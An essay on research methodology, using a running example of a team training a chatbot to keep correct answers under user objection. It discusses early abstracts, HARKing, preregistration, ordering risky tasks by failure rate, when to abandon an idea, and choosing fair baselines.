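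The widest literature search belongs at the end, before the team writes that its result is new. By then the team can describe the finding precisely and look for it under the names that security researchers and psychologists use. It should also ask someone from each of those fields, who may recognise the idea under a name the team wouldn't have tried. A search this late may show that someone else has already published the finding. Perez regards even that as a win, because the team can compare the two sets of results and start its next question with stronger evidence.

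## Writing the abstract before the experiments

Researchers usually write the paper after they have finished the experiments. In his talk *How to write a great research paper*, Peyton Jones (2015), a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, recommends writing it as soon as there is an idea and doing the research afterwards. Konat explains in *How to Write a Great Research Paper*, a summary of the talk, that people who write at the end may discover only then that weeks or months of programming were no use for the paper.

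Peyton Jones would start with the list of contributions and make each one refutable. A claim to have proved a particular property is refutable, but "We study its properties" isn't, because no result could contradict it. The body of the paper then has to supply evidence for every item on the list, so the authors know to work on any item that still lacks it.

Whitesides (2004), in *Whitesides' Group*, gives similar advice, based on a 1989 handout for his chemistry group at Harvard. He thinks a good outline for a paper is also a good plan for the research. His outlines are mostly figures, tables and equations, with little text and with gaps for missing data. For each gap, the student says how the data will probably look and how to interpret them if the hypothesis is correct. Whitesides and the student then usually exchange four or five versions, often with more experiments in between. He starts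 a little later than Peyton Jones, once the basic structure of the project is visible, and he tells students not to write the abstract until the paper is complete.

In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) describes a quicker check. Before doing any research, he often imagines that every experiment turns out exactly as he wants and writes the conclusion he could then draw. If he can only repeat the results, he drops the project. For the chatbot team, "the flip rate fell" would only repeat the results. A more useful conclusion would be that a few thousand conversations can fix the problem without making a chatbot stubborn, because other developers would then know what to do.

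*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025) offers a format for an early abstract, reducing a paper to one to three specific claims, each supported by one to three key experiments. But Nanda assumes that the researchers have already done most of the work and believe the claims. A team that uses his format before the experiments is listing claims it hopes to make, so it should also write down what would show each of them to be wrong.

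### A draft for the chatbot project

The team with the 40% flip rate has done its reading and sent the chatbot a few hundred messages. It now plans to train the model, and might draft this abstract:

> Chatbots often abandon correct answers when a user objects. We trained a chatbot on ___ conversations containing objections, and its flip rate on new questions fell from 40% to ___%, compared with ___% for a simple instruction in the prompt. It still corrected ___% of its wrong answers when the user supplied the right one. The flip rate also fell to ___% for kinds of objection we left out of the training data.

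The third sentence reveals a gap in the plan. The team had intended to collect only conversations in which the assistant keeps a correct answer, but a model trained on those might learn never to change its answer. The team also needs conversations in which the assistant gives up a wrong answer. Noticing this in a draft takes a few minutes and saves the team from having to collect data and train again.

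Suppose the untrained chatbot corrects 150 of its 200 wrong answers when the user supplies the right one. The team can then turn the draft into a list of experiments.

| Claim | Experiment | Result that would sink it |
|---|---|---|
| Training lowers the flip rate | Object to correct answers on unseen questions, before and after training, with three random seeds | An average flip rate above 30% after training |
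| Training works better than an instruction | Tell the untrained model to keep answers it has good reason to believe, and repeat the test | A flip rate as low as the trained model's |
| The model still accepts corrections | Supply the right answer whenever the model is wrong | Fewer than 130 corrections out of 200 |
| The improvement carries over to new objections | Leave one kind of objection, such as claims to be an expert, out of the training data and test on it | A flip rate still near 40% for that kind |

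The thresholds are judgments, and another team might choose 25% or 35% for the first. The team should choose them before seeing the results, because anyone who has spent a month getting to 33% can find a reason why 33% is good. A result that seems to refute a claim also needs checking, since a silent bug like the one in the formatting script could make the first claim look false. The second experiment needs no training, which is a reason to run it first.

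### When a draft comes too early

Leo Gao, the OpenAI interpretability researcher, gives nearly the opposite advice. He thinks researchers are most productive when they don't think about what will go into the paper at all. They should run experiments that satisfy their curiosity until they have convinced themselves that something is true, after which the final runs for the paper are easy. He says this applies to people who already have good research intuitions. Someone without them may need a draft to notice that a month of interesting experiments doesn't support any claim.

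Nanda's account of the research process helps to settle this disagreement. He says that after choosing a problem, a researcher goes through three stages. In exploration, the researcher gathers information and may not yet know the right question. Understanding begins when the researcher has specific hypotheses to test. In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and collects enough evidence to convince a sceptical reader. Researchers often go back a stage when a result makes no sense.

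Gao's advice fits exploration. When the chatbot team first types objections into a chat window, it doesn't know whether the model gives in to politeness, persistence or claims of expertise. An abstract written beforehand would be a guess, and might lead the team to test only that guess. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis when they are still exploring. He suggests keeping a document of the most interesting results instead, which makes it easier to see connections between them.

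The draft becomes useful at the start of the understanding stage, because by then the team can say what would count against its hypothesis. By the distillation stage, little disagreement remains. Nanda usually tells the people he supervises to start distillation a month before a conference deadline, since writing often reveals missing experiments. He also warns against aiming for a conference paper from the start, because it can lead people to choose questions that look good over ones that matter.

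All this advice rests on personal experience, and none of these researchers compares projects that began with a draft to projects that didn't. Peyton Jones's examples also come from programming languages, where researchers may know in advance what they need to prove or build. Machine learning results are harder to predict. Carlini starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, so writing a full draft of each would waste much more effort than writing four sentences.

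### How a draft can mislead its author

Suppose the training fails and the flip rate stays at 40%. The team divides its 800 correct answers into 20 subjects with 40 answers each, and sees that the model gave up only 10 of its history answers, or 25%. Someone suggests that historical facts are easier to defend because they come with dates and names. The team then rewrites the abstract to predict an improvement in history, and presents the 25% as confirmation. But even if the true flip rate is 40% in every subject, chance alone will typically leave the lowest of 20 subjects at about 25%.

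In 1998, the psychologist Norbert Kerr called this HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. He defined it as presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it came before them. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) recounts Kerr's worry that the practice would "translate Type I errors into theory". A Type I error occurs when a test finds an effect that isn't there.

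That paper disputes the harm, arguing that a story invented afterwards doesn't change the statistical test. It also notes that Kerr conceded that people who openly theorise after the fact can build theories on false alarms too. The paper is right about the test, but readers of the history paper would draw a different conclusion if they knew about the other 19 subjects. Researchers can solve much of the problem by saying that they thought of the hypothesis after seeing the data. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) describes this practice. The chatbot team could report the history result that way and test it on 1,000 new history questions.

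Some senior researchers have recommended HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). Chambers and Tzavella (2021) cite advice by the psychologist Daryl Bem, which they describe as rewriting hypotheses to "predict" the results, and they connect the practice to journals' preference for confirmed hypotheses. Whitesides comes close to it when he tells students not to worry if their data turn out to test a different hypothesis better, but to write down both hypotheses and pick the best combination of hypotheses, objectives and data. He and Peyton Jones also tell authors to leave out the history of the project and lead with the main results. That makes papers easier to read, but it removes the information readers need to tell whether a hypothesis came before or after the results.

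Researchers can also suppress a hypothesis that failed, which *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) counts as another form of HARKing. The chatbot team would be doing this if it quietly dropped its claim about accepting corrections after the model failed that test. Keeping dated drafts would preserve a record of the claim. Nanda advises recording which results came before a claim and which came after. He adds that even a successful prediction can mislead. Before he had the key evidence, he once predicted which algorithm a small network would learn. He felt very confident when the evidence fitted, but later work found that the network was doing something else.

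Researchers who write a draft also risk becoming attached to its story, as the design students did to their first sketches. Nanda says the search for a good narrative tempts people to ignore results that contradict it. One precaution is to write a second abstract for the opposite outcome, for example that training a chatbot to keep its answers also makes it keep its mistakes. A team willing to publish either abstract has less reason to hope for a particular result.

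### Private drafts and preregistration

Preregistration is a public commitment, whereas a draft abstract can stay private and change every day. As *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes it, researchers post their hypotheses, experimental design and planned analysis on a public site that records the date. They then follow the plan as closely as possible and report any departures.

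Some recent machine learning papers use "pre-registered" more loosely. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), it means that the researchers wrote a prediction to a file before collecting the data and recorded the file's date and digital fingerprint in their own project repository. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports ten hypotheses that were registered internally before the data was scored. Six were false, two were supported, one was partly supported, and one was deferred. Outsiders have to trust the researchers about the dates, but a paper that reports six failed predictions is more believable than one that reports only the two successes.

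A registered report goes further than preregistration. A journal reviews the question and methods before the results exist, and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

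Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce selective publication, false positives or both. The comparison can't show how much of the gap these reductions explain, because researchers choose the format themselves and may choose it for riskier hypotheses. Still, a 96% success rate is hard to believe for guesses about human behaviour. Machine learning may have a similar problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids, and 93% of those articles claimed to beat traditional methods.

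Machine learning researchers have tried registered reports on a small scale. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, describes a 2019 trial in computer vision, a 2020 pilot at NeurIPS and a second NeurIPS workshop in 2021. Authors submitted a proposal without results, and reviewers judged the argument and the experimental design. If the proposal was accepted, the authors ran the experiments and could then submit a full paper. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 completed papers, and *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the 2021 workshop's website, lists ten accepted proposals. The organisers called the 2020 pilot successful, but they gave no count of positive and negative results to compare with the 44% in psychology. The workshops showed that people will submit and review papers this way, but not whether doing so makes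 the published results more reliable.

Experiments on language models have renewed interest in preregistration. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that these experiments need it more than most, because trying another prompt or model takes seconds and costs pennies. She tested whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, and across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. In her template, researchers give the exact model versions, the full prompts, and the number of prompts they tried before choosing one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to run the experiment on a model that has not yet been released, since a prompt tuned to give the desired result on one model often fails on another.

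### Two failed hypotheses about user objections

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studied a problem much like the chatbot team's and preregistered two hypotheses before generating any data. The first was that a model's stated confidence would rise after a user argued for a wrong answer, while a classifier reading the model's internal activity would show no such rise. Stated confidence instead fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second was that, after the user's argument, the classifier would be better than stated confidence at telling whether the model's answer was right. The classifier's advantage was only 0.06, which could have been due to chance.

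Tran reported both failures and looked for what the data did show. Whether the user's message contained an answer mattered most. One model got 119 of 200 trivia questions right. When the user only said the answer seemed wrong, the model abandoned 71 of its 119 correct answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones. When the user objected and named the right answer, it corrected 65 of the 81. But when the user stated a wrong answer, it abandoned 77 of the 119.

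The chatbot team would have to revise its draft after reading this. Its tester objects without offering an alternative answer, so a model that ignores these objections but accepts any answer a user supplies could still do well on the first and third claims. The team needs another experiment, in which the user proposes a wrong answer to a question the model got right.

Tran labelled the new finding exploratory and then preregistered two further studies of errors that remained after the question was repeated once. The claim would fail for a model if any message that didn't contain an answer corrected at least 15% of these errors. No message did under the planned scoring method. Under a second method, in which language models judged the answers, one message had 24 corrections out of 160 for one model, exactly 15%, so Tran reported that the result did not replicate for that model under that method.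 Tran also noted that, by the same method, nine of the 24 answers had been right from the start.

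## Testing the riskiest part first and deciding when to stop

The chatbot team has a draft abstract and a list of experiments, and now has to decide what to do first. The order should depend on both how likely each part is to fail and how long it takes. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt says he used to start with the easy parts by default, then hit an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the plan and most of the work. Researchers often recommend starting with the part most likely to fail. This is better, but it leaves out time.

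### The ordering rule

Suppose every part of a project must succeed, and the team stops at the first failure. Part 1 succeeds with probability p₁ and takes time t₁, and so on, and the outcome of one part doesn't change the chances of the others. The team always does the first part, does the second only if the first succeeds, and does the third only if both succeed. Its expected total time is therefore

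t₁ + p₁t₂ + p₁p₂t₃ + …

Now take two neighbouring parts, A and B, and swap them. The swap doesn't affect the parts before them. It doesn't affect the parts after them either, because the team reaches those only if A and B both succeed, in whichever order it does them. Only the time spent on the pair changes. Doing A first takes t_A + p_A·t_B on average, and doing B first takes t_B + p_B·t_A. A should go first if

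t_A + p_A·t_B < t_B + p_B·t_A, which rearranges to (1 − p_A)/t_A > (1 − p_B)/t_B.

Each side of the last inequality is a part's chance of failure divided by its time, or (1 − p)/t. Whenever a part with a lower ratio comes just before one with a higher ratio, swapping them saves time, so the best plan is to run the parts in decreasing order of this ratio. With ten parts, this takes ten divisions and a sort, while trying every possible order would mean checking 3,628,800.

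The rule comes from factory inspection. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, recounts that Price posed the problem in 1959 for items that go through a series of tests until they fail one. Price solved it by evaluating every sequence. Mitten then proved that inspectors could instead divide each test's cost by its chance of rejecting the item and start with the smallest ratio. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969) with finding the result independently.

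In 1975, Simon and Kadane studied the reverse problem, a search that ends at the first success. In their example, which Geiger and Barnett describe in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, someone digs for treasure chests at several sites. If the digger can visit the sites in any order, it is best to start with the one that has the highest chance of treasure per unit of cost. Swapping success and failure gives the rule for projects, which is to start with the part that has the highest chance of failure per unit of cost.

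### Why two calculations disagree

Steinhardt gives an example of two tasks, an easy one that takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one that takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. If the easy task goes first and fails, the researcher saves the 240 minutes the hard task would have taken, so the expected saving is 0.1 × 240, or 24 minutes. If the hard task goes first, the expected saving is 0.6 × 30, or 18 minutes. The easy task should therefore go first, even though the hard one is six times as likely to fail.

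He then repeats the calculation with a failure rate, −ln(p)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, so now the hard task should go first.

The answers differ because the first calculation assumes that the researcher learns of a failure only at the end of a task, while the second assumes that a failure can show up at any moment, with the same chance in every minute. Under the second assumption, a four-hour task that will fail usually ends early, so the hard task takes about 157 minutes on average and the easy one takes 28. Dividing each task's chance of failure by its average time gives exactly its failure rate. The ordering rule still holds, as long as t means the time a researcher expects to spend on a part, including attempts that end early.

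The order makes little difference. Starting with the easy task saves 6 minutes out of about 250 under the first assumption and adds just over a minute under the second. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are somewhat wrong in practice, and he sorts chances of success into rough buckets because he can't estimate them precisely. He can estimate times more precisely, with an average error of about 30%, after practising with a daily log of predicted and actual times.

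Rough estimates are enough when the parts differ a lot. In another of his examples, one task takes 12 hours with a 90% chance of success and another takes 2 hours with a 65% chance. Doing the short task first saves 4.2 hours on average, compared with 12 minutes for the other order.

### The chatbot project in hours

The three main parts of the team's project are building the full dataset of conversations, confirming that flips occur reliably when testers reword their objections, and finding a training method that fixes the problem.

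| Part | Hours | Chance of success | Chance of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dataset | 40 | 95% | 0.125% |
| Confirm the flips | 2 | 70% | 15% |
| Find a training fix | 30 | 40% | 2% |

A team that starts with the dataset, then confirms the flips and then works on the fix should expect to spend 40 + 0.95 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.7 × 30 hours, or 61.85. The rule recommends doing the check first, the fix second and the dataset last, which takes an expected 2 + 0.7 × 30 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 40 hours, or 34.2. Both orders involve the same tasks and have the same chance of success, about 27%, but the second has a lower expected time because the team tends to learn of a failure sooner.

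The fix is the riskiest part, but the check still goes first because it takes only two hours. That order should change only if the check's chance of failure is below 4%, far less than the team's estimate of 30%.

The plan has a gap because the team can't train a model without data. If it has to build the whole dataset before the fix, the best order is check, dataset, fix, which takes 49.95 hours on average. To reach 34.2 hours, the team needs a substitute for the dataset, such as a small set of conversations its members write by hand. This saves time if writing the conversations takes less than 22.5 hours and the set is good enough to show whether the fix works.

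### Finding out without finishing

The handwritten conversations are an example of de-risking, which means finding out with little effort whether part of a project can work before building it. Steinhardt estimates that sorting tasks by failure rate improves efficiency by a factor of two or three, and thinks that de-risking can improve it much further. His basic pattern is to de-risk every part as far as possible before carrying out the plan. For a large dataset, he would download a few thousand examples, read several and compute some summary statistics before setting up the rest. Someone who does this with four datasets may discover, before training any models, that none is suitable.

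A quick trial can be worth running even if it misses some failures. Suppose a four-hour trial on the handwritten conversations would catch two-thirds of the training fixes that won't work and never reject one that does. After a successful check, the team would then start the 30-hour attempt only 60% of the time, and the expected total would fall from 34.2 hours to 28.6. A trial that also rejects good fixes still saves time, but the team loses some successes, so it should know what a small dataset can and can't show.

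Steinhardt suggests that mathematicians de-risk a proof by running simulations to see whether the claim is true before trying to prove it. A counterexample to an intermediate step rules out any proof that relies on that step. If a technique would work equally well under weaker assumptions, a counterexample to the claim under those assumptions shows that the technique can't prove the claim, even though the original claim may still be true.

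Another way to find out early whether an approach can work is to measure an upper bound on its performance. Steinhardt's example is a system with three interacting components, one of them difficult to build. A researcher can first use a fake version of that component that has access to the test answers. If the system still performs badly, building the real component won't fix the problem.

The chatbot team might plan a component that estimates whether the model's first answer was right, to help the model keep correct answers when users object. Before building it, the team could use the answer key to tell the model which of its answers are correct. If the model still gives up 25% of its correct answers under objection, even a perfect estimator would leave the flip rate at about 25% in that system. If the rate drops to 2%, the component may be worth building. A baseline shows what a simple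 method already achieves, so the baseline and the answer-key test together give the range in which a new method could help.

Cheating on the wrong component can hide the main risk. If the team's biggest doubt is whether any estimator can tell right answers from wrong ones, using the answer key in place of an estimator leaves that question untested. In such cases, Steinhardt recommends cheating on everything else. The team could test a real estimator and have a person decide whether to keep each answer.

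### The monkey and the pedestal

Astro Teller runs X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative technology. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Teller (2016) imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He thinks the team should spend no time on the pedestal at first, but that some people will build it anyway because, when the boss asks for an update, a fine pedestal looks better than a list of reasons why monkeys are hard to teach. Building the pedestal has almost no chance of failure, so under the ordering rule it belongs near the end, even if it is quick.

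Teller's real example is Foghorn, a project to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Making the fuel was relatively straightforward, but the harder question was whether it could compete on cost. X would stop investing if the team couldn't show this was possible within five years. The team eventually chose to end the project to free resources for others. Teller says managers need to show long-term commitment before people will cheerfully try to prove their own ideas wrong.

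His example makes the choice look easy because the pedestal is certain to succeed and useless without the monkey. In research, the easier part can fail, and it can be useful even if the harder part doesn't work. A fairly safe part can also be tested first if the test is quick, as in the two-hour check.

A part that looks unpromising may also need to come early because a more important one depends on it. In the treasure example, a digger can't reach a promising layer without removing the soil above it. Simon and Kadane showed that the digger should treat such layers as a block and compare whole blocks. Suppose the chatbot team has no substitute for the dataset and also needs a privacy approval, which takes 10 hours and has a 5% chance of failure. That is 0.5% per hour, four times the rate for the dataset alone. But the dataset and the fix together have a 62% chance of failure and take 68.5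 hours on average, or 0.9% per hour. The team should therefore build the dataset and try the fix before applying for approval, if the rules allow that order.

The best order also changes if some parts would be useful even when the project fails, because the rule counts all earlier work as worthless once a part fails. For Schulman, a subproblem of knot tying turned out to matter more than knot tying itself. If the chatbot team could still use its dataset to test future models after the fix failed, it would have less reason to leave the dataset until last. Scripts that speed up later experiments can also be worth writing early, though Steinhardt notes that people build better-targeted tools once they have more experience of what they need.

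### What one failure rules out

A failed machine learning experiment often doesn't show that the idea is bad, because a good idea can fail through a bug or a bad setting. Steinhardt argues that after one failed experiment, a researcher has tried perhaps 0.1% of the ways to implement an approach. For example, if an approach has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, there are 1,000 combinations. If the researcher can test each step alone, 30 tests are enough, but often nothing works until several steps are right at once.

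He therefore tries to rule out whole approaches, and after every failure he asks why it happened. He once spent months on methods that were all failing for the same reason, and later realised that after a couple of weeks he already had enough data to see this. He doesn't treat a loss of enthusiasm as evidence that an approach won't work. When he feels pessimistic, he tries to show that the approach can't work, and if he can't, he often becomes more optimistic.

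When exactly one component caused a failure, a version of the ordering rule applies to finding it. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review, explains that the best order comes from dividing the time needed to test each component by the probability that it is the cause, then testing from the smallest result to the largest. A one-hour check of the formatting script should come before a ten-hour search for a better learning rate unless the learning rate is more than ten times as likely to be the cause.

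Probability theory can show how much a failure should change a researcher's mind. Suppose the chatbot team gives its training idea a 30% chance of being sound, and each attempt has a 40% chance of revealing this if it is. A sound idea fails the first attempt 60% of the time, and an unsound one always fails. After one failure, the chance that the idea is sound is

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 0.18/0.88, or about 20%.

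After three quick attempts fail, the probability that the idea is sound is about 8%. One careful attempt with an 80% chance of revealing a sound idea would also lower the probability to about 8% if it failed. The careful attempt is the better use of time if it takes less than three times as long as a quick one.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the same bug deletes the user's objections from the training data every time, the second and third failures provide almost no new evidence, and the estimate should stay closer to 20%. This is why asking what caused a failure, as Steinhardt does, matters more than counting failures.

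### When switching costs more than persisting

Schulman warns that researchers often get a new idea while struggling with an old one, and that the new idea's first results usually disappoint too. He makes an exception for ideas that are quick to try and could be very valuable. To check for switching too often, he suggests looking back over several months of work. It should include many small dead ends, but most of the time should have gone into projects that produced something, such as a paper or blog post. Many half-finished projects that were "not definite failures" are a sign of switching too often.

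In the team's case, whether he is right depends on how much work it takes to find and set up a new idea. A new idea with the same 30% chance has a 12% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, compared with 8% for the old idea on its second. If new ideas are easy to find and take no work to set up, the team should switch after every failure. But if setting up a new idea takes as much work as two attempts, someone who switches after each failure will need, on average, the equivalent of 25 attempts to reach a success. Giving each idea up to three attempts reduces this to about 20, and allowing a fourth raises it slightly.

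Schulman and Steinhardt disagree less than it seems. Steinhardt tries "harder and earlier" than his colleagues to show that an idea can't work, but he doesn't abandon it without a reason. Schulman doesn't object to dropping a project that has definitely failed, but he worries about people who quit before they know whether it works. He suggests that people tempted by new ideas set aside a fixed amount of time for side projects, perhaps one day a week, though he hasn't tried this himself.

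Before it begins, the team can also decide when to stop. It might first confirm that the training code can teach the model something easy, then allow three attempts with different data and learning rates. If none brings the flip rate below 30%, the team would stop and write down what it tried. This limit, like Foghorn's cost condition, is easier to set before anyone has spent 30 hours on the fix.

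### Sutskever's case for belief

Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the 2012 image-recognition system, gives a stronger defence of persistence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in a November 2025 interview what research taste is, Sutskever said he is guided by a sense of how AI should be, which he gets partly from thinking about the brain. He thinks the brain's folds probably don't matter, but its neurons probably do because there are so many of them. He also looks for beauty and simplicity. The more of these qualities an idea has, the more confident he is in what he calls a "top-down belief".

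This belief, he said, "sustains you when the experiments contradict you". Someone who always trusts the data may abandon the right direction because of a bug they don't know about. They can't decide from the experiment alone whether to keep debugging or give up, so they need some other reason to think that something like the idea has to work.

The same arithmetic supports him up to a point. A researcher who starts out 80% sure, with the same 40% chance per attempt, is still about 46% sure after three failures. Continuing is reasonable for that person but may be a mistake for someone who started at 30%. But the arithmetic can't show that 80% was the right starting point. Hinton was equally convinced that capsules would be a breakthrough, and also drew on the brain for ideas. Even a researcher who starts at 80% should eventually lose that conviction, because six failures that don't share a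 cause reduce it to about 16%. The company X asks its staff for a similar mixture of belief and doubt. X's *The Monkey, the Tiger Beetle and the Language of Innovation* describes the ideal as "passionately dispassionate", and acknowledges that this is uncomfortable to keep up for the 5 or 10 years that most of its projects take.

### Returning to an abandoned approach

A researcher who drops an approach can return to it later. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who can either think of a new approach, at a cost, or keep working on an old one. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and only a valid one can solve the problem. The problem may also be easy or hard, and a hard one takes longer to solve even with a valid approach.

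If a researcher knows how hard a problem is, the best policy is to work on one approach for a fixed time, then switch to another and never return. That time is longer when new approaches require more resources. If the difficulty is unknown, the best policy includes returning to earlier approaches. Failure on a second approach is evidence that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem the first approach may have failed only because it needed more time.

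In one of Wu's examples, three-quarters of approaches are valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast if it is easy. The person works on the first approach until time 1.06, on the second until 2.12, and then on both until 2.25 before starting a third. By Wu's formulas, the chance that the first approach is valid is about 41% when the person leaves it, and rises to 43% after they have worked equally long on the second without success. Over the same period, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 60% to 69%.

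A hard problem slows down every valid approach, so the old approach doesn't become more likely to succeed quickly. But the prospects of a new approach also get worse, and it still takes effort to start, so extra time on the old approaches becomes worthwhile. The person also spends longer on each approach as more approaches fail. The person never stops trying new approaches if hard problems are merely slow to solve, but eventually finds none worth starting if hard problems are impossible.

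This is a mathematical result about an idealised researcher who knows all the probabilities and can return to old work without extra effort. Real researchers forget how their code worked, so returning takes effort. The result is still a reason to record how much effort each abandoned approach received, and Schulman keeps a separate list of ideas he has set aside for later. If the chatbot team's second and third training methods also fail, the team should consider whether it gave the first one enough time.

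### A million trials on proteins

Data on when scientists persist are rare because laboratories seldom publish their failed attempts. But the Protein Structure Initiative, a $1.3 billion American programme that ran from 2000 to 2015, required its laboratories to report every trial in their work on the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Zhuo's *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* analysed 961,260 trials on 335,553 proteins and found that about 98% of the trials failed.

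At each of the four largest laboratories, the median protein got one trial. A few got far more, including one with 5,410. Zhuo compared the laboratories' choices with several simple rules. The rule that matched best starts with a protein's expected reward, adds a bonus if the protein has had few trials, and subtracts a penalty if the laboratory hasn't tried it recently. So the laboratories spread their trials widely and seldom returned to proteins they had left for a long time.

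Zhuo then simulated what would have happened under other rules from 2005 onwards. At one laboratory, trying every new protein once and then always choosing the most promising would have raised total rewards by up to 28%. Always choosing the most promising protein, with no effort to explore, would also have beaten that laboratory's actual record. At the other three laboratories, the rule that best matched their own behaviour did better than every alternative by a wide margin, although one laboratory's records contain serious date errors.

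The simulations don't test Wu's model or show how long a machine learning researcher should persist. These laboratories had tens of thousands of proteins to choose from and used standard procedures, so switching to another protein was easy. A trial either produced a structure or didn't, and coming close once didn't make the next trial more likely to succeed. A researcher with two ideas and a possible bug has fewer alternatives and less certain results, and both are reasons to persist longer.

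Zhuo also estimated that the laboratories' total rewards would have nearly doubled if they had known each protein's true chances in advance, compared with a 28% gain from a better rule for choosing among proteins. No laboratory could have had perfect information, but the size of the gain suggests that a researcher unsure whether to quit or persist should first look for a quick test of whether the idea can work.

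## Starting with the simplest baseline

Suppose the chatbot team puts 30 hours of work into training, and the flip rate falls from 40% to 20%. Then someone takes the untrained model and spends a minute adding one sentence to its prompt, telling it to keep answers it has good reason to believe, and the flip rate is 22%.

The team measured each rate on 300 questions that the chatbot had first answered correctly, so the trained model gave in on 60 of them and the prompted model on 66. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p measured on n questions. For the difference between the two rates it is

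√(0.20 × 0.80/300 + 0.22 × 0.78/300) = 0.033, or 3.3 points.

Two standard errors either side of the measured gap give a rough 95% range. That range runs from the prompt being about 5 points better to the training being about 9 points better, so the team can't tell which method is better. The team would need about 3,300 questions per method for a 2-point gap to equal two standard errors. The fall from 40% to 20%, by contrast, is more than five standard errors.

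Using the same 300 questions for both methods can reduce the noise, because only the questions where they differ matter. If only the trained model gives in on 18 questions and only the prompted model gives in on 24, the gap is 6. Chance typically produces a gap of about √42, or 6.5, so the result is still a tie.

The prompted and trained models tie only on the flip rate. The team also wanted a chatbot that accepts valid corrections, and decided in advance that accepting fewer than 130 out of 200 would count as failure. If the prompted model accepts 120 and the trained model 148, only the trained model passes, so the training was worthwhile, though not for the reason the team expected.

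### What each baseline rules out

Each kind of baseline rules out a different uninteresting explanation for a result. Some are easier to see with a second tool the team might build, a detector that predicts whether the chatbot is about to abandon a correct answer.

| Baseline | In the chatbot project | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Coin flips predict 50% of cases correctly | The detector has learned nothing |
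| Commonest answer | Always predicting "it will keep its answer" is right 60% of the time | The score comes from one outcome being more common |
| No input | A detector trained on blanked-out conversations | The detector ignores the conversation |
| A prompt | One added sentence | The training was unnecessary |
| A well-tuned older method | A published training method with the same data and number of attempts | The gain comes from data or effort, not the new idea |
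| Human performance | People facing the same objections | The test is too hard or too badly labelled for anyone to do well |

A detector that is right 62% of the time is well above chance, but a rule that ignores the conversation is right 60% of the time. Karpathy's recipe includes a no-input baseline for a similar reason. A network that does no better with real inputs than with blank ones isn't using them.

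It can also help to give a model only a trivial part of the input. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well using only the last character. They also found that a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Native speakers in an earlier study had disagreed with 13%, so a model would have to reproduce the dataset's mistakes to get a perfect score.

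### Why baselines are often weak

Researchers may spend months on their own method and only an afternoon on the baseline. Suppose both methods have a true flip rate of 22%, where lower is better, and chance moves each run's result by about 2 points. If the researchers try ten settings of their own method and report the best, they will get about 19% on average. A single run of the baseline will average 22%, so the three-point lead comes entirely from the extra attempts. In a fair comparison, researchers give both methods the same number of attempts, choose each method's best setting on one set of questions, and report its result on another.

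In 2018, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom gave several language model designs the same automated tuning and found that a standard design from the 1990s beat newer ones. In 2020, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retested methods for teaching networks which items are similar. Under equal conditions, the methods had improved only marginally despite years of reported progress.

Differences in test settings can have the same effect as unequal tuning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small models that other groups had trained to solve math problems. One popular test, the 2024 AIME competition, has 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. When only the random seed changed, scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, shifted scores by up to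 15 points, and running the same test on different computers shifted them by up to 8.

They then tested every model the same way, ten times each on this exam. One starting model averaged 28.7%. Open-RS1, a version of it with added reinforcement learning, averaged 28.9%, although its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests for the Open-RS models. DeepScaleR, another version, averaged 37.0% and was the only one that clearly improved across the benchmarks.

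The choice of baseline also changed the conclusion. On a set of 500 problems, reinforcement learning raised one 7-billion-weight model's score from 64.3% to 79.4%. But the model's developers had already publicly released a version trained to follow instructions, which scored 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten random seeds on small tests, using the best temperature for each model, and setting an output limit high enough for the model to finish its answer.

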